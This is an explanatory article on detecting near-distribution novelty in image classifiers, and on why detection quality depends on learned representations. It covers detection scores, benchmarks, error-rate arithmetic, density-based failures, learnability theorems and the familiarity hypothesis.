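# Near-distribution novelty detection and the quality of learned representations

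## What is near-distribution novelty, and why would a cautious system need to detect it?

Near-distribution novelty is input that falls outside the classes a machine-learning model was trained on but closely resembles one of them. For a classifier trained on 100 species of bird, an example is a photograph of a 101st species that looks much like one of the 100. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns the photograph to one of its 100 species, often with high confidence. A novelty detector computes a single number from the network's internal state or output and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the input. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, where the known classes are easy to specify and pictures of other classes are easy to collect.

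### Stopping when the situation is new

Much of the interest comes from a proposal about safety. Designers cannot foresee every situation a deployed system will meet, but it may be enough for the system to recognise an unfamiliar one and then stop or ask a person.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that a model whose working conditions differ from its training data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which might use harsh cleaning materials that worked on the factory floor but do damage in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Detecting poor performance seems much less demanding than performing well. The paper points out that a model with no hope of predicting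 accurately on new data might still estimate that its own error is large, which is enough for it to stop.

Dietterich (2017), in the published presidential address *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. No model can include everything that might matter (a car will start only if it has fuel, a working battery and no potato in the tail pipe), and learning a richer model takes more data. One of the address's eight ideas for coping with this is to put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector computes a score A(x) for each input x. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system rejects the input; otherwise the classifier answers.

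Dietterich's group had learned the need for novelty detection when it trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, which biologists count to judge the health of streams. The system did well on test images of those 54 groups, but a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided the whole space of possible images into 54 regions, so the system would classify every twig as an insect. Rejecting low-confidence predictions helped only partly. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects.

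Later work makes the same proposal with other mechanisms. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe a self-driving car that warns its driver and hands over control when it sees something it never met in training. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) say that rejecting an input can mean requesting human help, steering towards a safe state or declining to predict. None of these writers holds that detection can fully replace understanding. Another of Dietterich's eight ideas is to expand the model, because he thinks existing systems fail mainly because they "have a model of almost nothing". Amodei and colleagues add that a system that must act quickly may have no time to ask, and that for complicated outputs it may be unclear what to ask. Still, the stronger claim that detection can replace understanding is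 tempting, because detection looks much easier.

The objection to the strong version is that a system may need understanding to notice that something is new in a way that matters. A robot that doesn't understand how a cat differs from a cushion has no reason to stop for an unfamiliar cat but not for an unfamiliar cushion. A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* gives this objection some support by stating that a system must take into account as many variables as possible to detect anomalies.

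### What counts as new

Closed-set classification and open-set recognition are easy to confuse. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write C for the known classes and U for the unseen ones. In closed-set classification, every test image belongs to a class in C, and the model returns a probability p(y|x) for each known class y given the image x. Closed-set accuracy is the share of these images that the model labels correctly. In open-set recognition, an image may belong to a class in C or U, so the model must also return a score for whether the image belongs to C at all.

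Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the in-distribution (ID) data, which the task defines as known. It overlaps so heavily in practice with open-set recognition that Yang and colleagues treat the two as the same problem studied under different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, training on some classes and hiding the rest, and they discourage extra training data. OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and quite different datasets as novel. Those datasets may differ in resolution, framing or camera as well as in content, so a detector can score well by recognizing a different camera rather than new content.

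An input can be new because it belongs to an unfamiliar category, which is called semantic shift, or because it belongs to a familiar category but looks different, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so an input can show either or both. For a system that has learned to recognise cars from photographs but has no category for bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a sketch of a car is a covariate shift. Usually, the system should flag the bicycle as unfamiliar but recognise the sketched car without stopping. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a hospital may want a model to refuse any input that departs from its training conditions.

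Deployments mix these cases. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, a dissertation from Dietterich's group, Tematelewo (2024) criticizes novelty-aware vision systems for mostly handling one type of novelty, while a camera in the field has to deal with strange objects, changed lighting and odd viewing angles together. A system that detects only that something is different cannot choose the right response to each.

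The distance of a new input from the training data matters, as well as the kind of novelty. The standard example uses three collections of small images. CIFAR-100 has 100 everyday classes, including types of fish, flowers, trees, insects and household devices. CIFAR-10 has ten other classes, such as automobiles, cats, deer and frogs, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD and the house numbers are far-OOD.

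In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) compare earlier methods on near and far novelty using AUROC, the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random novel one. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%. Several methods came close to 99% against the house numbers, but the best reached only about 85% against CIFAR-10. Pretraining on broad data has since raised that figure. Fort and colleagues also tried the near task by eye, on images drawn at random from both collections, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. Their score was imperfect even though they had to remember only ten classes rather than a hundred, so part of the difficulty lies in the images.

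Near and far novelty lie on a scale, and the border between them is partly a convention. One measure, the confusion log probability, is based on how readily classifiers mistake novel images for known ones. For each known class, it is the logarithm of the average probability that the classifiers assign to that class across all the novel images. Values closer to zero mean more confusion. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets the border at −6.5. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, SVHN, a set of house-number images, falls between −9.08 and −7.52, well within the far region. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SVHN ranges from −7.25 to −6.27, which includes values on both sides of the border.

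Near-OOD inputs are usually the hard case for most methods, but greater distance from the training data does not guarantee easier detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues built synthetic test images that look nothing like photographs, such as a broken camera might produce, and found that surprisingly many detectors struggled with them, particularly detectors that do well on natural images. For a similar reason, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests "extreme" novelty as a separate category.

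### From an image to a detection score

A neural network classifies an image in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into a vector of numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a small standard network), and a final layer turns that vector into one raw number per class, called a logit. The vector is the representation, or embedding, of the image, written f(x). The pretrained network that produces it is the backbone. A function called the softmax then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K known classes into probabilities that add up to one:

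$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

A detection score can use only what is in this chain. Four basic scores recur throughout the literature, each written here so that a higher value means a more familiar input.

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its favourite answer:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_{c}\;p(y=c\mid x)$$

It needs no extra machinery, and it remains the usual baseline. Its weakness is that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take a classifier with three classes. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the top class a probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −3, although the evidence for the top class was twice as large in the first case. The maximum logit score keeps that information by skipping the softmax:

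$$s_{\text{MLS}}(x)=\max_{c}\;z_c(x)$$

Vaze and colleagues prefer the maximum logit to the maximum softmax probability because images of unseen classes tend to produce embeddings of smaller magnitude. The logits reflect this magnitude, but the softmax normalises much of it away.

The other two scores bypass the classifier's answer and look at where the embedding lies. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean embedding μ_c of each known class from the training data, together with a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how widely embeddings spread around their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class mean:

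$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_{c}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the space so that a step counts for more in a direction where known images hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot. The formula treats each class as a single, roughly Gaussian cloud and needs class labels to find the means.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes neither assumption. One stores the embeddings of the training images and measures how far the new image lies from the k-th closest of them, x₍ₖ₎:

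$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\,\lVert f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

Using the k-th nearest neighbour rather than the closest keeps a single stray training image from distorting the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

Dozens of refinements exist, and none performs best in every setting. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested 18 detectors on three standard backbones that classify images from ImageNet-1K, a widely used dataset with 1,000 everyday categories. On near-OOD images, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 79.0% with ViT-B/16, a transformer, but 55.4% with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The maximum logit scored slightly higher than the maximum softmax probability on ResNet-50 (76.5% versus 76.0%) but five points lower on ViT-B/16.

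### The benchmarks

The CIFAR pairs are the oldest of the common tests and the quickest to run. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), from Vaze and colleagues, is designed to isolate semantic shift by grading how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones. It grades birds, cars and aircraft by labelled attributes, such as bill shape, and ImageNet classes by their distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. The other sets in the table all use the ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes.

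| Benchmark | What plays the part of the novel input |
|---|---|
| CIFAR pairs | CIFAR-10 for a model that knows CIFAR-100, or the reverse (near); SVHN house numbers (far) |
| SSB, fine-grained | Unseen birds, cars and aircraft, for models that know 100, 98 and 50 classes |
| SSB-hard | The 1,000 further ImageNet categories closest to the known 1,000 |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes |
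| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known classes |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 hand-curated images from 637 classes |
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 images of 110 plant species |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 surface patterns |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be novel |

The figures for ImageNet-OOD come from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Most of the other figures come from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who made NINCO because they distrusted earlier test sets. They define an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found known objects in 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O, compared with 2.5% of the iNaturalist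 plants.

Such errors penalise the better model. One supposedly novel picture shows a flying fox with oranges behind it, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence, and the evaluation counted that as a failure to detect novelty. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. Scores on SSB-hard therefore understate how well detectors work, and the gap grows as models improve.

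### Two measures and a worked example

AUROC summarises how well a score ranks inputs over all possible thresholds, but a deployed system has to pick one. The most common metric for a single threshold is FPR95, the share of novel inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. The name confuses people because "positive" here means known, so a false positive is a novel input that the system accepts. Most engineers would call that a missed alarm, and would use "false alarm" for a known input that the system rejects, a rate that FPR95 fixes at 5%.

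Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%. The detector wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, or 495, and correctly rejects 40 of the novel ones. The system therefore stops 535 times, and only about one in thirteen of those stops is warranted. The detector accepts the other 60 novel inputs, and the classifier assigns each of them to a known class.

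An FPR95 of 60% is realistic for near-OOD detection on ImageNet. In Shin and Kim's tests, the best single detector missed between 63% and 66% of near-OOD images, depending on the backbone, and the best result after they added their own signal was 61%. Their average includes the heavily contaminated SSB-hard dataset, so the true rate is probably somewhat lower. Far-OOD detection is much easier, and the best detector missed just under 20% of those images. In the worked example, a 20% miss rate would mean catching 80 novel inputs instead of 40, but there would still be about six needless stops for every warranted one.

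Most of the stops are needless because novelty is rare, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare it is. If half of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the same detector would stop 2,250 times, and 2,000 of those stops would be warranted. Benchmarks are closer to this second case. The ImageNet part of SSB has 50,000 known test images and 50,000 from the hard unseen classes. If one input in a hundred were novel, even a perfect FPR95 of zero would leave 495 needless stops and 100 warranted ones.

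Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the system still caught 40 novelties, half of its stops would be warranted only if it rejected no more than 40 of the 9,900 known inputs, or 0.4%. A detector that ranks near-OOD images as poorly as current ones do will rarely achieve that. Dietterich reports a small experiment with a threshold that caught most novelties. The detector was trained on the letters A and B and had to reject C to Z, and missing fewer than 5% of the new letters meant rejecting half of the familiar ones. At those rates, the system would catch at least 95 of the 100 novelties in the 10,000 inputs but would stop needlessly 4,950 times. The experiment is old and the detector was simple, so the exact rates mean little today, but any threshold on an imperfect score involves the same tradeoff.

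The detector still has some use. Its 535 stops catch 40 novelties, whereas the same number of random stops would catch about five, and the share of novel inputs among those the system accepts falls from 1% to 0.63%. That may be worthwhile where a stop takes a few seconds of someone's attention, but it is less so where stops are more disruptive. Tematelewo's dissertation deals partly with blocked rain gauges in weather networks, where each false alarm can send a technician to a station for nothing. In a car, each false alarm would hand control to the driver, and if twelve of every thirteen handovers are unnecessary, the driver may be slow to respond to the one that is needed.

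For a system that relies on stopping as its main protection, the 60 missed inputs matter more than the 495 needless stops. The detector missed the novelties that scored as most familiar, so a second safety check that uses the same representation is likely to pass many of them too. Amodei and colleagues warned more generally that a safety check that depends on a trained model can fail silently when the data change. If an unfamiliar animal and a familiar rug have nearly the same embedding, adjusting the threshold cannot separate them, because every threshold that stops the robot for the animal will also stop it for the rug.

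## Why does detecting novelty depend on the representation at all?

A detector can't separate inputs that its embedding confuses. A novelty test that didn't use a learned embedding would still depend on how the inputs are described. Such a test might measure how much a new input resembles the old ones or estimate how improbable it is, but both resemblance and improbability change when the description changes.

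### Resemblance needs a choice of features

In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), the physicist Satosi Watanabe set out the ugly duckling theorem, which implies that two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling if we measure likeness by counting the predicates they share. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each bird, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same birds. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates: one true of no bird, three true of a single bird, three true of a pair, and one true of all three. The swans share exactly two of these, the one true of just A and B and the one true of all three birds. Each swan also shares exactly two with the duckling.

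The same is true for any number of objects: n objects have 2ⁿ predicates, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. The two swans are more alike than the other pairs only if some predicates count for more than others. Suppose "has a long neck" is the predicate true of only the two swans, and it counts three times. The swans then score four, while each of the other pairs still scores two.

People wouldn't count a predicate like "is either swan A or the duckling" because they already know which features matter in birds, but nothing in the counting rules it out. A neural network makes the same kind of choice through its weights, which determine what goes into the embedding and how strongly. The theorem doesn't specify where the choice should come from. It could come from evolution, the design of a camera, or training on unrelated pictures, so the theorem doesn't prove that only a system that understands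 the known classes can detect novelty.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point without a counting argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He argued that calling two things similar says very little unless one specifies in what respect. In one of his examples, an onlooker at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and a passenger cares about who owns it and where it is going. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why.

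What counts as novel also depends on the purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that tracks the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. This doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species. A model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better for that purpose.

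### Low probability is not a neutral test

Novelty detection depends on the representation even when a detector only estimates how often each kind of input occurs and flags the improbable ones, without anyone choosing in advance which features matter. For continuous data such as images, any exact input has probability zero, so detectors use probability density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Unlike probability, density depends on the units used to measure the data.

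Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the standard formula for what happens to a density when one re-describes each input x as u = f(x), using an invertible function f. In one dimension it is:

$$p_U(u)=\frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\,du/dx\,\right|}$$

The density falls where the function spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For example, a factory might make cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, where the side length x has density 2x, so large cubes are more common than small ones. An inspector could record the side, the area of a face (x²) or the volume (x³). Each of these numbers determines the other two, so no information is lost.

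| What the inspector records | Density | Cube with a 0.1 m side | Cube with a 0.9 m side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, x³ | 2/(3x) | 6.67 | 0.74 |

A detector that flags low probability density will flag the small cube if it uses side length and the large cube if it uses volume. If it uses face area, both cubes have the same density, so it has no basis for flagging one over the other. The factory makes the same cubes in all three cases, and 1% of them have sides shorter than 0.1 m whichever measure is used.

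Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any data and essentially any continuous, positive score on the inputs, there is an invertible change of representation under which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. These results assume a perfect density model, so more data or a larger network would not remove this dependence on the representation.

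Their conclusion rests on the principle that, with unlimited data and capacity, an invertible change of representation should not change which inputs count as anomalies. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. It is reasonable to think that some representations are better than others and that a detector should benefit from a good one. The disagreement matters little here, because if a density test is trustworthy only in a good representation, then detecting novelty still depends heavily on the representation.

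A popular fix is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on what one measures. In a high-dimensional bell curve, the density is greatest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it, where d is the number of dimensions. Judged by distance, a point at the centre is therefore atypical despite its high density. But the average of a sample's coordinates is nearly always close to zero, as it is at the centre, so by that measure the centre is typical.

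The ratio of the density of known inputs to the density of novel inputs stays the same when the inputs are re-described, because the factor |du/dx| appears in both densities and cancels. But the ratio requires a guess about how novel inputs are distributed. A plain density test also relies on such a guess, because it implicitly assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over the space in use.

Li and colleagues give a small example in which this guess matters more than the quality of the density model. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the known data is centred on 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same density. Using that density as a detection score gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the known data very badly, but it ranks inputs from left to right, which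 is the best possible ranking here and gives an AUROC of about 92.1%.

### Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

The problem also appears in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models, which learn the distribution of images instead of their labels. One was Glow, an invertible network that computes an exact density. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains images of cats, frogs and trucks, then measured the likelihood it assigned to the house numbers in SVHN. These datasets are far apart, and most classifier-based detectors handle such cases well.

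Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the images it had trained on. Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This means the density of a typical house number was higher by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

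Other pairs of datasets gave similar results. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The reverse didn't happen, since Glow trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

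As in the formula above, Glow's density is the product of the density of the image's internal code and a factor for how much the network stretches space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the first term mostly behaved as hoped and was slightly lower for house numbers, but the stretching factor outweighed it. They then built a version of Glow in which that factor was the same for every image, and it still gave the house numbers higher density. For models of this kind, they could explain the difference using the means and variances of the pixels and the curvature of the model's density. These quantities have little to do with whether a picture shows a frog or a digit.

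Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to imperfect models. If known and novel images never overlap, a perfect model would give novel images a density of zero, so any failure must come from poor estimation. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the images are so cleanly separated, because even slight random noise makes two collections overlap in pixel space. Results from later models have not settled the question. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a much more capable image generator, that had been trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist's plants reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them, so its reconstruction error gave little sign that they were new.

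A better fit can even make detection worse. The Mahalanobis score from the previous section corresponds to a density model of the embeddings, with one bell-shaped cloud for each class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread of these clouds for a ResNet-50 with an equal spread in all directions. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved steadily as the model's fit to the known data got worse.

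### What the learnability theorems prove

These failures concern particular methods, which leaves open whether any method could be guaranteed to work. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question, extending their 2022 conference paper, "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?". The learner trains only on known inputs and is then tested on a mixture of known and novel ones. It must label the known inputs correctly and reject the novel ones.

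A domain D is a pair consisting of one distribution of known inputs and one of novel inputs. Let R_D(h) be the expected error of a detector h on that domain, and let A(S) be the detector that an algorithm A produces from a training sample S of size n. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h}R_D(h)\right]\le\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

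for every domain in the collection. With enough data, the same algorithm has to come close to the best achievable detector whatever the novelties turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty in all possible domains, because known and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose known images occasionally fall in some region of the input space. If novel images are common there, the best detector rejects everything in that region. If novel images never occur there, the best detector accepts everything in it. The training data are identical in both domains, so no algorithm can produce the best detector for each.

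Fang and colleagues show that, even when known and novel data do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image has 3,072 values with 256 settings each, which allows so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical use. More usefully, they find that detection can be learnable when the known images differ clearly from the novel ones in both content and style, as in far novelty. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

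The theorems are about worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that they make the problem look more hopeless than it is. The paper relaxes the definition of learnability to let the amount of data needed vary between domains. Even then, knowing only that the known and novel inputs don't overlap is not enough, because any finite sample leaves gaps between the training points where novelties could lie. But detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every possible known input.

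Their algorithm for this case accepts an input only if the training sample rules out a novelty there. With a guaranteed gap of τ, it accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, which is nearest-neighbour detection with threshold τ. If the known inputs also fit inside a region of limited size, one sample size is enough for every domain.

The distance τ is measured in some space, and the choice of space determines how much data the method needs. Covering a region with balls of half the radius takes roughly 2ᵈ times as many balls in d dimensions, so in the 3,072 dimensions of a small image, the worst case requires an impractical amount of data as the gap between known and novel inputs shrinks. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, which reduces the data needed. But a new bird species may differ less from a known one in pixel distance than two photographs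 of the same bird in different light differ from each other. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties. One of their examples is that a suitably trained network can put known and novel inputs far apart in its representation. Near-distribution detection then depends on whether the particular network does this.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

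Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on the known classes often will not have learned the features that separate those classes from novel inputs, because training rewards it only for telling the known classes apart. Detectors that use embeddings measure whether an input lies far from the training data in the space produced by that training, and detectors that use the outputs measure uncertainty about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from outside the known classes, which is what a novelty detector has to determine.

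In their clearest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it classified 95% of test images correctly, then showed it dogs. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network can rely on fur, legs or a face, and dogs have all of these. The dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained on automobiles and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

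Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They separated two possible causes of the Mahalanobis score's mistakes.

The embedding may lack the information needed to distinguish novel images from known ones. To test this, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled embeddings of both known and novel images, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. A real detector could never have this training data. They attributed the oracle's remaining errors to indistinguishable features.

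The embedding may also contain the information mixed in with a great deal that doesn't help. For this they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. They applied it to known and novel embeddings together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only those. This also requires having the novel images in advance. If A is the AUROC of each method, the total error splits up as follows:

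$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Choosing the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the right directions differed for each kind of novelty. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants. This is the ugly duckling problem in a real network. The detector must weight the embedding's many features, and the best weighting depends on novelties it has not seen.

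Detectors that use the classifier's outputs have a further difficulty because a classifier can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so the network divides its probability among several correct labels. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. Networks can also be confident about novel images. On pictures of striped patterns, every output-based score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

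They report similar trouble with language. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection at the usual threshold. This example is weaker because the new pairs came from image captions but the task and its possible answers were the same. The change is therefore a covariate shift, and in many applications the model should answer normally.

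Li and colleagues go on to test several popular remedies:

- Combining embedding scores with output scores helped on some datasets and networks but not on others. Where dogs and cats have the same embedding, they also have the same outputs, so a combination adds nothing.
- Outlier exposure, in which the network learns to be unsure about a set of example novelties, improved detection for most new classes. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.
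- An extra "none of these" class worked only for novelties like the examples. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how unsure a system is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, although the number of unknown things in the world does not. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

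Much of this evidence is persuasive, but Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible". Their oracle is linear and uses only the network's last embedding. A more flexible classifier might detect differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers may keep details that the last one has dropped. The oracle's error is a useful estimate of what the representation lacks, but it may be too high.

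### Encoders that did not train on the task's classes

The title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests a problem with all current methods, and they say that larger models and more data don't remove it. Their main evidence comes from a ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from huge numbers of images without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error with this network was still over 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. But they concede that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, because a network that sees more varied data is likely to learn more features that happen to separate known inputs from new ones.

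Part of their argument doesn't apply to such a network. In the dog example, training never rewarded the network for distinguishing dogs from cats. DINOv2 training never used the 1,000 ImageNet labels as its target, so it put no particular pressure on the network to discard information that those labels don't cover. Every training method may discard something, but that alone no longer predicts that a given task will need the missing part, so this has to be tested by experiment. In the dog example, the Mahalanobis score fell about 46 points short of a perfect AUROC. With DINOv2 and ImageNet-OOD, the features account for a little over 5 points of the shortfall. The two numbers come from different tests and are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Some of the remaining error may also come from the images, as it seemed to when Fort and colleagues judged the CIFAR pair by eye.

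The argument about irrelevant features still applies, and the problem may be worse for a broader encoder. If an encoder represents lighting, background, pose, material and species, a new photograph can be unusual in more ways, most of which are irrelevant to classifying birds. Li and colleagues' results fit this. As networks grew, a wide gap remained between the best practical detector and the oracle, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the novelties closed much of it. So broad pretraining can provide the features that distinguish a new species from a known one without identifying which features a detector should use.

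Their objection to output-based scores applies wherever a softmax over the known classes produces the score, however the encoder was trained. Even on a broad encoder, such a classifier can still split probability between two correct labels, a problem that a nearest-neighbour detector on the same encoder doesn't have.

### Noticing what is missing

Detectors built on classifiers do work better than chance in many near-distribution tests. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation they called the familiarity hypothesis. They suggested that a detector based on the maximum logit succeeds mainly because a new object lacks familiar features, and not because the detector registers the features that make the object new.

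The logit for a known class is a weighted sum of the numbers, or features, in the embedding. Many features are high when an image contains some pattern, such as a wheel or a wing, and near zero when it doesn't. An object from a new class usually activates fewer of them, so the logit for every known class is lower, and so is the largest logit. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a fixed activation threshold. Images of the known classes averaged about ten such features, while images of the other four classes averaged about six.

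That pattern could come from a picture's background as easily as from the object. To check, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and bicycles, and blurred the object in each test picture while leaving the background sharp. Features that weakened under blurring must respond at least partly to the object. They then took 857 pictures of new objects and worked out which features had lowered the maximum logit. Some features respond to the presence of a known object and raise the logit for its class. In the picture that scored as most novel, these features accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5. Across all the pictures, they explained nearly all of the variation in the score.

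The hypothesis also predicts when detection should fail. Hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects did cut the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. A picture with one familiar object and one new one should pass as familiar, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. This would be a serious weakness for a robot or a car, since new things usually appear among ordinary ones. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object in a scene and scoring it separately, which would help only if the object finder also picks out things it has never seen.

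Their prediction that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. They expected this because the maximum logit uses only the features that matter for each class, and in their tests it did win easily, by 88.3% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10. But all of those tests used convolutional networks. The Mahalanobis score did far better on a vision transformer in Shin and Kim's later tests, so its weakness depends partly on the backbone.

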